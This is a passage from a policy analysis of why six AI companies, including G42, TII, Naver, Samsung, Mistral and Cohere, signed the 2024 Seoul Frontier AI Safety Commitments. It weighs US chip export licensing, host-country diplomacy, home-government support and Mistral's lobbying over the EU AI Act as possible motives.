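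Mistral's own words therefore fit concern about severe risks worse than any other explanation. The company could still have signed honestly, because someone who doubts that AI will ever become catastrophically dangerous can promise to stop at a threshold he never expects to reach, without expecting to give anything up. The same person would have good reason to want to take part in others' discussions of thresholds. Mistral might also have signed because the British asked and refusing would have looked bad, which fits its silence on the day at least as well.

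### What the hosts gained from a wide list

Both governments said much more about why they wanted these companies than the companies said about why they had joined. Sunak called it "a world first" for so many leading AI companies from different parts of the globe to agree to the same commitments, and said this set a precedent for global standards. Donelan spoke of "better representation across the globe" and described Britain as a world leader in AI safety that was galvanising other nations. In its closing statement on 22 May, the UK government again listed the companies' regions as the US, China, the Middle East and Europe.

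The signatories' geographic spread served as a reply to two criticisms, that such pledges were too Western and that voluntary promises are weak. Infosecurity Magazine described the companies that had made promises at Bletchley as a Western-centric group, and a pledge by American firms alone would have invited the same description. When Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary promises were enough, a UK government spokesperson said that the agreements spoke for themselves and cited the companies from the US, Europe, the UAE and China as setting a precedent for global standards. Much of this answer was about where the companies came from, although the question was about enforcement. Jamie Moles, a manager at the security firm ExtraHop, told Infosecurity that the pledge felt like "a classic case of empty promises".

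South Korea wanted to be seen as a maker of AI rules. Half a year before the pledge, the Ministry of Science and ICT's *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (2023) presented the next summit as a step towards "becoming a global leader in normative discussions on AI". In *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, Yoon (2024) listed his own speeches on digital norms and his government's Digital Bill of Rights, and said he hoped the summit would advance AI governance worldwide. He named the digital divide and fake news made with deepfakes as dangers, but did not mention catastrophic misuse.

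His ministers were just as open about the benefit to Korea. In Asia Business Daily's *"Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors"… 'Seoul Ministerial Statement' Adopted*, the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, hoped for a "Seoul Effect" and spoke of the leadership Korea had secured by hosting. The foreign minister, Cho Tae-yul, said the Seoul agreements set a new standard for international discussions of AI governance. Samsung's and Naver's signatures made the claim more credible, since a country that wants to shape rules for AI companies benefits from having some of its own.

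The Korean government also followed up, but on the Seoul AI Business Pledge rather than the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In November 2024, Samsung, Naver and four other Korean companies told a science ministry conference how they were carrying out the business pledge, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung, Naver, and Others "Will Create Trustworthy AI"... Public-Private Discussions on Safety*. That pledge includes promises about watermarks and trustworthy products.

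This strengthens the case that the invitation mattered. The hosts needed companies from outside the United States, so a firm in Abu Dhabi, Paris or Toronto was valuable to them partly because of where it was based, and it would not have had to push for a place. Donelan's visit to Naver is the clearest public sign that the hosts sought out such firms. By Naver's account, she toured the building, encouraged its responsible approach to AI and said she looked forward to meeting again in the UK, all before the company had signed anything.

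## US chips, US partners and the two Abu Dhabi signatories

G42 wrote its framework announcement largely for American partners, whose trust could help it get AI chips. Nvidia designs most of the specialised chips used to train and run large AI models, and in May 2024 it needed an export licence from the US Commerce Department to ship its best ones to the UAE. If G42 signed the Seoul commitments to improve its chances of getting chips, there should be some trace of the pledge in the dealings between Abu Dhabi and Washington over those licences, which began in 2023 and were still going on in late 2026.

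### Why the UAE needed licences

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts countries into groups that largely determine what American companies may send there without a licence. Until 2026 the UAE was in two restricted groups, one for chemical and biological weapons and one for missile technology, according to BIS's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026). In October 2023 BIS extended its controls on advanced AI chips, until then aimed mainly at China, to more country groups, including the missile group. The UAE therefore came under the chip controls because of its missile listing, which no AI company could have changed through good conduct.

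BIS decided on licences one application at a time, so a company could still improve its own case. Officials worried most that chips sold to an approved buyer, or their computing power, might end up serving China, a problem known as diversion. G42 was a difficult applicant. According to the Associated Press' *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024), it had faced spying allegations over its ties to an alleged spyware app, and claims that it could have secretly gathered Americans' genetic material for the Chinese government.

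G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, was also the main Emirati lobbyist for chips. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that officials he led began pressing for access in the last two years of the Biden administration, a period that includes the Seoul summit. The people who controlled G42 therefore almost certainly wanted American chips when it signed, but it is much less clear whether they thought a voluntary safety pledge would help them get any.

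### G42's break with China and the Microsoft deal

Signing a voluntary pledge was a very small step for G42 compared with giving up its Chinese suppliers. In late 2023 it announced that it was cutting ties with Chinese technology firms, selling its investments in China and moving to equipment from elsewhere, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*. "We cannot work with both sides," Peng Xiao, its chief executive, said that December.

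On 16 April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Microsoft's Azure cloud. Until then most of G42's money had come from Abu Dhabi. Its first American shareholder, the private equity firm Silver Lake, had invested $800 million in 2021, a few months after Mubadala announced that it was putting $2 billion into a Silver Lake fund.

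The investment came with the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement (IGAA). Despite its name, this is a binding agreement between two private companies, which drew it up in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. In a later account of its spending in the UAE, Microsoft explained that the agreement holds both companies to American standards or better in several areas:

- cybersecurity and the physical security of facilities
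- export controls and technology transfer
- data protection and responsible AI
- "know your customer" checks, in which a provider finds out who is really buying its services

These headings closely match the fear of diversion. Suppose a company registered in Dubai wants to rent a few thousand chips in a G42 data centre. Customer checks should reveal whether a Chinese firm is behind it, physical security should stop anyone from removing the chips, and the transfer rules should limit what G42 may pass on to its other partners. Responsible AI, the only heading close to the subject of the Seoul commitments, appears with data protection. The two companies do not appear to have published the agreement, so outsiders know its headings but few of its terms.

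Microsoft also consulted members of Congress from both parties and their staff, and changed the draft in response. The New York Times said the Biden administration had largely orchestrated the deal to "box out China". Middle East AI News considers that description simplistic and points to Microsoft's own interest in the region's cloud market. But it agrees that the deal addressed American security concerns, and it leaves open how much the IGAA would help when G42 wanted something from other American companies.

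The host governments announced the Seoul commitments five weeks after the Microsoft deal. The short gap fits the chip explanation, but the order of events also matters, because by 21 May G42 had already left its Chinese suppliers, accepted a Microsoft executive on its board and signed an agreement that American officials had helped to shape.

### Chips for Microsoft, then for G42

Microsoft got chips for the UAE long before G42 did. Under the Biden administration, it was one of few companies with licences to ship them there, which it attributes largely to its work on the cybersecurity and national security conditions attached. Microsoft says these licences let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the country. The A100 dates from 2020, and the industry often uses it as a unit for comparing newer chips.

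A week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to replace this case-by-case approach with a general system, the AI Diffusion Rule of 13 January 2025. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) promised unrestricted chip sales to 18 allies and partners. The rule barred sales to adversaries such as China and Russia and capped them for about 120 other countries, including the UAE. It also covered the weights of some advanced closed models and, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, set new security requirements for storing advanced chips.

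Exporters never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule's main provisions. They had 120 days to prepare, and Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) notes that some security requirements, for data-centre operators with advance approval, would not have applied until January 2026. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* reports that the administration promised a replacement but did not say when it would come or what it would contain.

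G42 published its safety framework in February 2025, less than four weeks after the Biden administration put the UAE in the capped group. G42 may have wanted to look responsible because it was worried about the caps. But the Seoul deadline was also only days away, so it is just as plausible that the company was simply keeping its promise.

On 15 May, two days after the withdrawal, Donald Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, attended the unveiling of a planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described it as a 5-gigawatt site, starting with a 1-gigawatt data centre, and called G42 the UAE's "national AI champion". Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation estimated that the full campus could support up to 2.5 million Nvidia B200 chips (The National, 2025).

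The campus was part of a new agreement between the two governments, the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. According to *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, the UAE promised strict measures against diversion, and both governments would strengthen customer checks. Only large American cloud companies and approved providers would have access to the computing power. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) refers to "robust US security standards and other efforts to responsibly deploy AI infrastructure". The mention of responsible deployment is the closest the agreement comes to the language of the Seoul commitments, but it concerns data centres, not the models that the Seoul commitments cover.

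The agreement did not bring immediate shipments. In September 2025 the Commerce Department approved new licences for Microsoft, under "updated and stringent" safeguards, for the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, which would nearly quadruple the company's earlier total. Smith said Microsoft had been close to running out of capacity in the UAE, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access* (2025). G42 was still waiting for its own licences in early November, almost 19 months after the IGAA. Smith, who sits on G42's board, thought it would help if more people in Washington knew about "all of the steps that G42 has taken", but said that nobody could predict the timetable.

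On 19 November, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. It gave the same allowance to Humain, a Saudi company that had not signed the Seoul commitments. Each GB300 has the computing power of several A100s, so this was considerably more than Microsoft's September licences allowed. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not list, and BIS would monitor compliance.

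G42 (2025) said that its Regulated Technology Environment, a compliance system approved under Commerce Department guidelines, would govern the chips. Xiao promised to match in the United States whatever the company built at home. Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN* describes the approvals as a significant shift from the Biden administration's restrictions on the Gulf. Soliman (2026), a Middle East specialist, made a similar point in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, tying the approvals to Trump's policy of using chip sales as a diplomatic tool, which he called "Compute Diplomacy".

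The approval was large, but 35,000 chips is about 1.4 per cent of the number Heim thought the campus could hold, so G42 would need the US government's goodwill for years.

### The 2026 rule and its deadline

On 10 July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the UAE out of both restricted groups and into Country Group A:5, alongside close American allies. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (BIS, 2026) gave two main reasons: the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for American security interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. BIS also cited the UAE's efforts to prevent diversion, and noted that it had reaffirmed its promise to match its AI investments at home with investments in American data centres.

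Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* explains that BIS must approve each commercial recipient by name, correcting press reports that had suggested the change opened almost the whole country to AI chips. In the full rule, BIS approved UAE government agencies, eight American companies and two Emirati ones, G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42. Other companies may apply, and BIS will consider their "compliance capabilities and track record" along with American security and foreign policy interests.

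The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply to keep it. BIS did not explain what becoming American would involve. Moving the legal headquarters might be enough, or the US might expect a majority American owner. Export control specialists interviewed for EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) had never seen such a condition and did not know how seriously to take it. June Park, a political economist interviewed for EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026), expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the approval without restructuring the company.

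In a report carried by the Hindustan Times, people familiar with the talks said Emirati officials had indicated that G42 planned to become mostly American-owned. If so, Abu Dhabi was ready to give up a great deal for chips. G42 sells sovereign AI, and part of its appeal to customers in the Middle East and Africa is that their data stays out of reach of American law. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would fatally damage that offer.

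The favourable treatment has other explanations, none of which involves AI safety. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company the Trump family had recently started. Democrats in Congress have called this a serious conflict of interest, which the White House denies. The UAE has also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. According to the Hindustan Times, Emirati officials approached the White House again after the war with Iran began, and argued that India's trade privileges had grown once it became a Major Defense Partner.

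### Did the pledge add anything to the IGAA?

The Seoul commitments do not appear in Microsoft's 2025 account of its work with G42, the Commerce Department's November 2025 statement, G42's release about the approval, or either of the July 2026 texts from BIS. Microsoft's April 2024 announcement predates them. As evidence that it and G42 took responsible AI seriously, Microsoft cited the IGAA and a foundation that the two companies had set up with an Abu Dhabi university in February 2025. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025), the UAE's ambassador in Washington credited the November approval to "sustained engagement between both governments" and mentioned Emirati investments in American data centres, energy and chip factories.

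This silence is fairly strong evidence that the pledge did not help G42 get chips. It is weaker evidence about what G42 hoped for in May 2024, because the company may have signed in the hope of a benefit that never came. Licence applications are also not public, so G42 may have cited its safety framework in one.

Unlike the IGAA, the pledge mostly does not cover what licensing officials cared about. The two do overlap in places, and one view is that the IGAA had already made the pledge redundant.

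| Subject | IGAA | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls and technology transfer | Covered | Not covered |
| Checks on customers | Covered | Not covered |
| Security | Cybersecurity and physical security | Protection of model weights, including against insiders |
| Dangerous models | "Responsible AI", terms not public | Thresholds, published framework, promise to halt |
| Force | Binding on both companies, with American and Emirati officials consulted | Voluntary, no outside check |
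| Visibility | Text apparently unpublished | Public text and public list of signatories |

G42's Seoul signature would have added almost nothing to what an official who had read the IGAA already knew about diversion. Licensing officials were also about as well informed as any audience G42 had, so a promise that nobody checks was unlikely to impress them.

The other view is that the pledge was a further public sign of the same alignment. The IGAA impressed people who had seen it or been briefed on it by Microsoft, but most journalists, many members of Congress and other American companies had not. For them, G42's name on a list with OpenAI, Google and Microsoft was easier to grasp. In May 2024 the Commerce Department included both BIS, which issues export licences, and the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up to test advanced models. A company hoping to please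 the department therefore had some reason to show an interest in both chips and safety. The IGAA also made signing easier for G42, which had already promised responsible AI and better security under that binding agreement.

The second view fits G42 better. G42 had sided with the Americans in 2023, and the invitation let it show this in public without giving anything up. But on this view the pledge mattered less than the chip explanation seems to require. G42 would very likely have signed without any hope that the pledge itself would bring licences, and it would very likely have received the same licences without signing. Access to chips depended on changes that were expensive or hard to reverse, such as giving up Chinese suppliers, and later also on the UAE's role in a war.

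The list of approved companies in the 2026 rule also suggests that the Seoul pledge did not influence BIS. The eight American companies on it include Apple and Oracle, which never signed. Anthropic and IBM did sign but are absent, perhaps because they had no data centres planned in the UAE. BIS also said it would look favourably on applications involving MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, which is not a signatory either. TII and G42 both signed, but only G42 is on the list.

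G42 could also get computing power without a licence to ship chips to the UAE by installing them elsewhere. By November 2025 it had facilities in France and several American states, and Core42 has since been expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts. Installing chips abroad made Washington's refusal less damaging to G42's own model-building, but it did not help with the campus, which the UAE wanted on its own soil.

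### TII rented its computing power

TII, the other Abu Dhabi signatory, built its best-known models without owning the chips. It trained Falcon-180B on Amazon's cloud with up to 4,096 A100s at a time, roughly a fifth of what Microsoft later accumulated in the UAE under the Biden administration's licences. TII released the model in September 2023, a month before BIS extended the chip controls. The controls apply to shipping chips, so a foreign institute generally needs no licence to rent time on an American company's machines.

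TII then moved to smaller models such as Falcon 2, so a shortage of chips was probably not its most pressing problem when it signed. But if the United States had restricted cloud rentals to Gulf customers, TII would have needed American approval as much as G42 did, so it may have seen some value in looking like a responsible customer.

No American company appears to have signed an agreement with TII like the IGAA. TII is a government institute with no shares to sell, so Microsoft could not have bought a stake in it and taken a board seat. Its American partnerships have been about research and technology, such as the joint AI and robotics laboratory it opened with Nvidia in Abu Dhabi in September 2025. Such partners care about talent, data and a showcase for their products, and a safety pledge would hardly have been decisive for them.

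The 2026 rule leaves unclear whether TII can receive advanced chips without a licence. BIS approved "government agencies of the UAE" but excluded state-owned corporations and agencies' contractors and grantees. TII's parent council is a government agency, but TII itself may not count as one. If BIS treats TII as part of the council, TII gained access through the UAE's defence ties and not through anything it did itself. Otherwise it would have to apply by name, as any company would.

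Chip access is therefore a much weaker reason for TII than for G42. The strongest argument that chips mattered to TII is that the same state backs both organizations and may have wanted both to sign so that it would look reliable in Washington. That is plausible, given how closely Abu Dhabi's leaders were involved in the chip negotiations. But a government with that aim had little reason to include a research institute that promised on the same day to keep releasing its models openly, since some American officials considered open release a risk in itself. A desire for prestige, or politeness in accepting an invitation, explains TII's signature at least as well.

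### Why chips explain little about the other four

Naver, Samsung, Mistral and Cohere had no comparable problem. The 2023 controls applied to certain country groups, which did not include South Korea, France or Canada. In January 2025 the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule, a general system for chip exports, placed all three among the 18 countries with no limit on chip sales, as Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* shows. The rule came too late to affect a decision made in May 2024, but it confirms how Washington regarded these countries. In 2026, after years of lobbying and a war, the UAE received treatment closer to what South Korea and France already had.

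For these four, the limits on chips were price and supply. Nvidia could not make enough chips in 2024, and a buyer needed money and a good relationship with the supplier. Two of the four already had American backers when they signed. Nvidia had invested in Cohere, and Microsoft had put $16 million into Mistral a few months before the summit. No sign has emerged that either backer asked for the pledge.

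A more general wish for standing in Washington is harder to rule out as a motive. Cohere had already joined the White House's voluntary commitments, so, rather like G42, it had much of the possible benefit before Seoul. Mistral and Naver's public criticism of American dominance suggests they were not seeking favour there.

Samsung had the most at stake with the Commerce Department. In April 2024, a day before the Microsoft deal with G42, the department offered Samsung up to $6.4 billion for chip factories in Texas. Samsung's plants in China also depended on American permission to import chipmaking equipment. The Texas subsidy is very unlikely to have depended on a promise about AI models, even though the timing fits nearly as well as it does for G42. The five weeks between G42's deal and its signing of the commitments are therefore weak evidence that the two were linked.

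Naver is a partial exception on chips. Some likely foreign customers for its sovereign AI were in the Gulf, where Nvidia needed an export licence no matter which company ordered the chips. A good reputation in Washington might have helped Naver with such projects, but in May 2024 this benefit was distant, and the licence would have depended mostly on the customer's country and on who would use the chips.

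## Home-government support for Naver, Samsung, Mistral and Cohere

The US government had little to offer these four companies. Their own governments could offer more, including investment, public contracts, computing power and places in state-visit delegations. If the national champion explanation is right, the companies signed the Seoul commitments to win or keep that support.

All four companies have received support from their home governments at some point. Support that began before May 2024 cannot have been a reward for signing, though a company that already relied on its government might have signed because the government expected it to. Better evidence of a link between support and signing would be a ministry that made funding conditional on the pledge or a safety framework, or that cut off a company for never writing a framework. No ministry in South Korea, France or Canada appears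 to have done either, and no official seems to have publicly cited the pledge as a reason for backing a company.

### Naver's ties to the Korean government

South Korea had an interest in Korean companies signing, since a pledge named after Seoul with no Korean signatory would have been embarrassing. But LG AI Research and SK Telecom attended the summit and did not sign, so either the government did not press them or they declined without visible consequences. How hard officials pressed Naver and Samsung is not public.

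Naver had close ties to the South Korean government well before the summit. In October 2023, during President Yoon's state visit to Saudi Arabia, the company won a contract worth about US$100 million to build digital models of five Saudi cities. Naver's head of AI, Ha Jung-woo, led the AI and data group of a presidential committee on digital government. Naver therefore did not need a safety pledge to get the government's attention.

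Its main idea later became national policy. Yoon lost office in April 2025. His successor, Lee Jae-myung, came from the rival party but brought Ha into the presidential office to run AI policy. *AI in South Korea* (2025), a paper setting out OpenAI's policy proposals for the country, cites a Korean headline from that June about how Ha and Naver's sovereign AI idea had won Lee over. The paper also reports that Lee's government has pledged 150 trillion won (over US$115 billion) of AI investment during its term, to be raised jointly with private companies.

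Home-government support has made Naver a kind of national champion. Naver won that support with an argument about who should build AI, and its safety framework seems to have played no part.

Naver has had mixed results selling sovereign AI abroad. Money Today (2026), a Korean business newspaper, reports that Naver Cloud, the group's cloud and AI subsidiary, completed a paid sovereign AI project with Thailand at the end of 2025, its first in Southeast Asia. The project included a model and an AI agent for tourism. Naver's overseas AI business now concentrates on Thailand and Saudi Arabia, and its memorandums of understanding with the Philippines and Indonesia seem to have led to nothing. A foreign ministry choosing a supplier might well want to see a safety framework, and Naver had such customers in mind when it published one. But its Saudi business began before the pledge, and there is no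 sign that the Thai project depended on the pledge.

### Korea's sovereign model competition

In 2025 the science ministry started a competition to build an "independent AI foundation model", a large general-purpose model that Korean companies and agencies could adapt without relying on foreign developers. Five consortiums competed, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, the start-up Upstage, and NC AI, the AI arm of a games company. Naver was the only one of the five leaders that had signed the Seoul commitments, and it had also published a safety framework, so the competition was a good opportunity for the government to reward a signatory if it wanted to.

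Naver released its first two models under the project on 29 December 2025. One was a reasoning model and the other was "omnimodal", meaning that it handles several kinds of input, such as text, images and sound. Naver (2025) described the omnimodal design as "built from the ground up". Seventeen days after the release, the ministry eliminated Naver and NC AI in the first round, as The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reported. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced.

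According to the Korean technology news site DigitalToday, Naver passed the benchmark tests in Korea's sovereign AI contest but failed the independence requirement. LG came first in all three benchmark evaluations. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026) explains that Naver had used another developer's pretrained weights for its encoder, the component that turns an input such as an image into numbers the rest of the model can process. The weights reportedly came from Alibaba's Qwen, a Chinese model family. Many developers reuse weights to save time and money, but doing so disqualified Naver because the contest was meant to show that Korea could do without foreign models.

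The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) reports that the ministry did not consider Naver's explanation in the evaluation. It also reports that the ministry would recruit another team and that eliminated teams could apply. DigitalToday reported the same day that Naver said it respected the government's judgment and was not considering a second attempt.

Naver, the only signatory in the competition, was eliminated in the first round, while three companies that had not signed advanced. This is strong evidence that the pledge did not earn Naver favourable treatment, at least from Lee's government. It is weaker evidence about what Naver expected in May 2024, when the competition did not exist and Yoon was still president. Officials also have little room for favours in a public contest with published scores. The ministry attributed the results to performance and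 independence, not safety policy.

Naver responded to losing by moving closer to an American supplier. In a July 2026 press release on a national "AI factory" with Nvidia and the Canadian investment company Brookfield, Naver said it was basing its HyperCLOVA X models on Nvidia's open Nemotron 3 Ultra models, adding its own data and training. This is awkward for a company whose founder had told the leaders in Seoul that a few dominant systems would shape how children understand their own history.

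In September 2026 the same ministry nonetheless chose a Naver-led consortium of 32 companies and institutions, ahead of one led by SK Telecom, to build a sovereign model for cybersecurity. According to the Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026), the government will lend up to 256 Nvidia B200 chips for ten months, while Naver will contribute 4,000 B200s and LG 256 chips of an older type. The state's share is about 6 per cent of the chips. Naver mostly gains official status and access to data from the organisations that run the country's critical infrastructure.

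The consortium plans two models, one for offensive capabilities. A model that is good at attacking computer systems poses close to the kind of danger that safety frameworks are meant to address, so here the ministry had a practical reason to ask for a framework. It said it based its choice on the breadth of the partnership, technical ability and development strategy, "among other factors". A safety framework may have been among those factors, but nobody mentioned one.

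The Korean state took Naver abroad, adopted its main idea, eliminated it from one programme and picked it for another, all for reasons unrelated to the pledge. This supports only a modest version of the national champion explanation. Naver already acted as the country's champion in May 2024, which would have made it difficult to stay off a list that Korea's president was about to announce.

### Samsung's value as a chip supplier

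On 23 May 2024, two days after the signing, Yoon announced a 26 trillion won (about US$19 billion) support package for the chip industry. No other support for any of the four companies came closer in time to the pledge, but the timing is not evidence of a link. The finance minister had said earlier that month that a package was coming, and it was open to the whole industry, including SK Hynix, Samsung's main Korean rival, whose group did not sign.

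Samsung's standing in Korea comes from its chips and phones and from a share of the economy too large for any government to ignore. Its AI models add almost nothing to that standing. Samsung did not lead a consortium in the sovereign model competition, which suggests that it was not trying to become the national champion in AI models.

The American laboratories also wanted Samsung for its chips. Training and running large models takes a lot of fast memory, and SK Hynix, Samsung and the American firm Micron make nearly all of the most advanced kind. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, toured a Samsung plant in January 2024, four months before the Seoul summit. That spring, Samsung's newest memory had not yet passed the tests of Nvidia, an important American customer, but a promise about dangerous AI models would not have helped it pass.

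Samsung, SK and OpenAI formalised their partnership on 1 October 2025, when their leaders met President Lee at his office in Seoul. The two Korean groups joined Stargate, OpenAI's programme for building data centres, with a plan to raise production of memory chips to 900,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips) a month. In a paper, OpenAI describes the partnership as a step towards Korea's aim of becoming one of the world's top three AI powers. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, since it also advises Korea in the same paper to keep sovereign AI for national security and leave other businesses free to use frontier models such as its own.

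SK received the same invitation and presidential meeting as Samsung without having signed in Seoul, which suggests that the pledge made no difference to OpenAI or President Lee. Samsung's lack of a published framework doesn't seem to have mattered either. METR's March 2025 count of published frameworks included Naver and Cohere but not Samsung, and seven months later Samsung's chairman met Altman at the presidential office.

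In September 2026 Samsung led a €3 billion investment in Mistral, another signatory. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said the investment "opens the door for further collaboration", according to The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026). Samsung makes memory, so it has good reason to want more buyers of AI hardware outside the United States, whether or not they signed the commitments.

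The national champion explanation is therefore very weak for Samsung. The company had nothing to gain at home from a pledge about models, although it would have lost some goodwill by refusing South Korea's president.

### Mistral and the dispute over the AI Act

French support for Mistral also came before the pledge, and it was more political than the support for the two Korean firms. Bpifrance, the state investment bank, was a shareholder from the company's first funding round in June 2023. That September the prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, appointed Mensch to a committee advising her on generative AI. The committee also included Cédric O, a former digital minister who had become an adviser to Mistral and held shares in it.

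The support mattered most in the last weeks of negotiation over the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's first draft, from 2021, regulated uses of AI such as screening job applicants, with stricter rules for riskier uses. After the success of ChatGPT, the European Parliament wanted to add duties for the developers of foundation models, regardless of how customers used the models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected. They proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead, at first without sanctions.

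Mistral was the French company with the most at stake, and Aleph Alpha, a start-up in Heidelberg, was its German counterpart. Mensch argued in public that the law should apply to products, not to the models underneath. If a recruitment company built a screening tool on a Mistral model, the company selling the tool would have to show that it was safe and fair, and Mistral would answer to its customers rather than to a regulator. Defenders of the Parliament's position replied that unless developers also had duties, legal responsibility would fall on small companies that cannot find or repair a flaw deep inside a model someone else trained. Their argument seems better than Mensch's for the most capable models, where the developer may be the only party able to test for the worst dangers. It is less convincing for small models with narrow uses.

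The negotiators compromised in December. All developers of general-purpose models would have to document them, with lighter duties for open models, and developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP would also have to assess and reduce serious risks. Within days Emmanuel Macron, the French president, complained that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced. Mistral Large, released two months later, was just above the threshold on Epoch's rough estimate, so the rules Mistral had fought were about to apply to it. Mistral announced its partnership with Microsoft the same day. This angered some members of the European Parliament, who had heard for months that Mistral needed lighter rules to become an independent European champion.

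This dispute explains Mistral's signature better than any subsidy does. In November 2023 the French government and Mistral both wanted codes of conduct for foundation models instead of law, and six months later Britain and South Korea offered Mistral such a code. Having just argued that self-regulation was enough, Mistral could hardly refuse, even though its chief executive thought the worst dangers were imaginary. EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day of the Seoul announcement, so Mistral could not have hoped to stop the law by signing. It could still hope to influence how the law worked in practice, because the EU had not yet written the code of practice for developers.

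This supports the defensive version of the rule-making explanation, in which companies make voluntary commitments to avoid legislation. Its bearing on the national champion explanation is less clear, because the French state and Mistral wanted the same thing and neither had to persuade the other. France also had reason to welcome a French signatory, since it was due to host the next summit in Paris in February 2025. There is no public evidence that the French government asked Mistral to sign.

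### French support after Seoul

On the eve of the Paris summit, where the signatories' frameworks were due, its host, President Macron, urged people in a television interview to download Mistral's assistant, Le Chat, instead of ChatGPT. Mistral seems not to have delivered a framework, as METR's count the following month included none from the company.

State support for Mistral continued to grow. In May 2025 Bpifrance, Nvidia and Abu Dhabi's MGX fund joined the company in a plan for a large AI campus near Paris. In December the armed forces ministry awarded it a framework agreement, which sets the terms on which the ministry can order Mistral's models, software and services. Army Recognition (2026) dates the award to 16 December and notes that the agreement also covers the atomic energy commission, the aerospace research office and the navy's hydrographic service. Military customers usually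 have their own security requirements, but the ministry's published account, as reported in The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026), covers who may use the models and which agency will oversee the arrangement.

Macron also took Mistral's Mensch with him when he visited South Korea in April 2026, and Mensch asked to meet the country's AI officials. One of those who received him was Ha Jung-woo, formerly of Naver, which had also signed the Seoul commitments. DigitalToday reports that they discussed how to carry out an AI package the two governments had agreed on the previous November, and that both sides considered sovereign AI central to national competitiveness.

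Other European governments have followed France in supporting Mistral. Mistral AI's *Government of Luxembourg integrates AI solutions across government operations* (2026) announced a partnership with Luxembourg in April and a contract for the country's defence ministry. In September 2026, Luxembourg became a shareholder in the Samsung-led funding round that valued Mistral at more than €21 billion.

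Most of the money in Mistral is private, and much of it is foreign. Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* lists Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and Salesforce's investment arm among the existing shareholders who joined the funding round, alongside Bpifrance and several European banks and funds. The American firm PSG Equity co-led the round with the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the Swedish investor EQT manages and The Straits Times describes as the EU's own fund. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip machinery, had bought 11 per cent of the company for €1.3 billion in 2025. Mistral, like Naver, is therefore only partly independent of the United States.

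France and its neighbours want Mistral to provide an alternative to American and Chinese AI. ABC Color's *El grupo francés de IA Mistral consigue 3.000 millones de euros* (2026) describes Macron's backing as a way to secure a sovereign European entry in a sector that American and Chinese giants dominate. The Straits Times adds that the Trump administration strengthened the case in the summer of 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its most advanced models. A government in this position is unlikely to stop supporting its only serious domestic developer over an overdue document.

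### Canadian money for Cohere

Of the four companies, Cohere has the timeline that best fits signing to win government support. Canada's April 2024 budget set aside C$2 billion for AI computing power without saying which companies would benefit, so Cohere could reasonably hope for some of the money when it signed in Seoul five weeks later. In December the government opened the fund, including up to C$700 million "to grow Canadian AI champions" (Government of Canada, *Canada to drive billions in investments to build domestic AI compute capacity*, 2024). The next day Cohere became the first company to receive any of it, with C$240 million.

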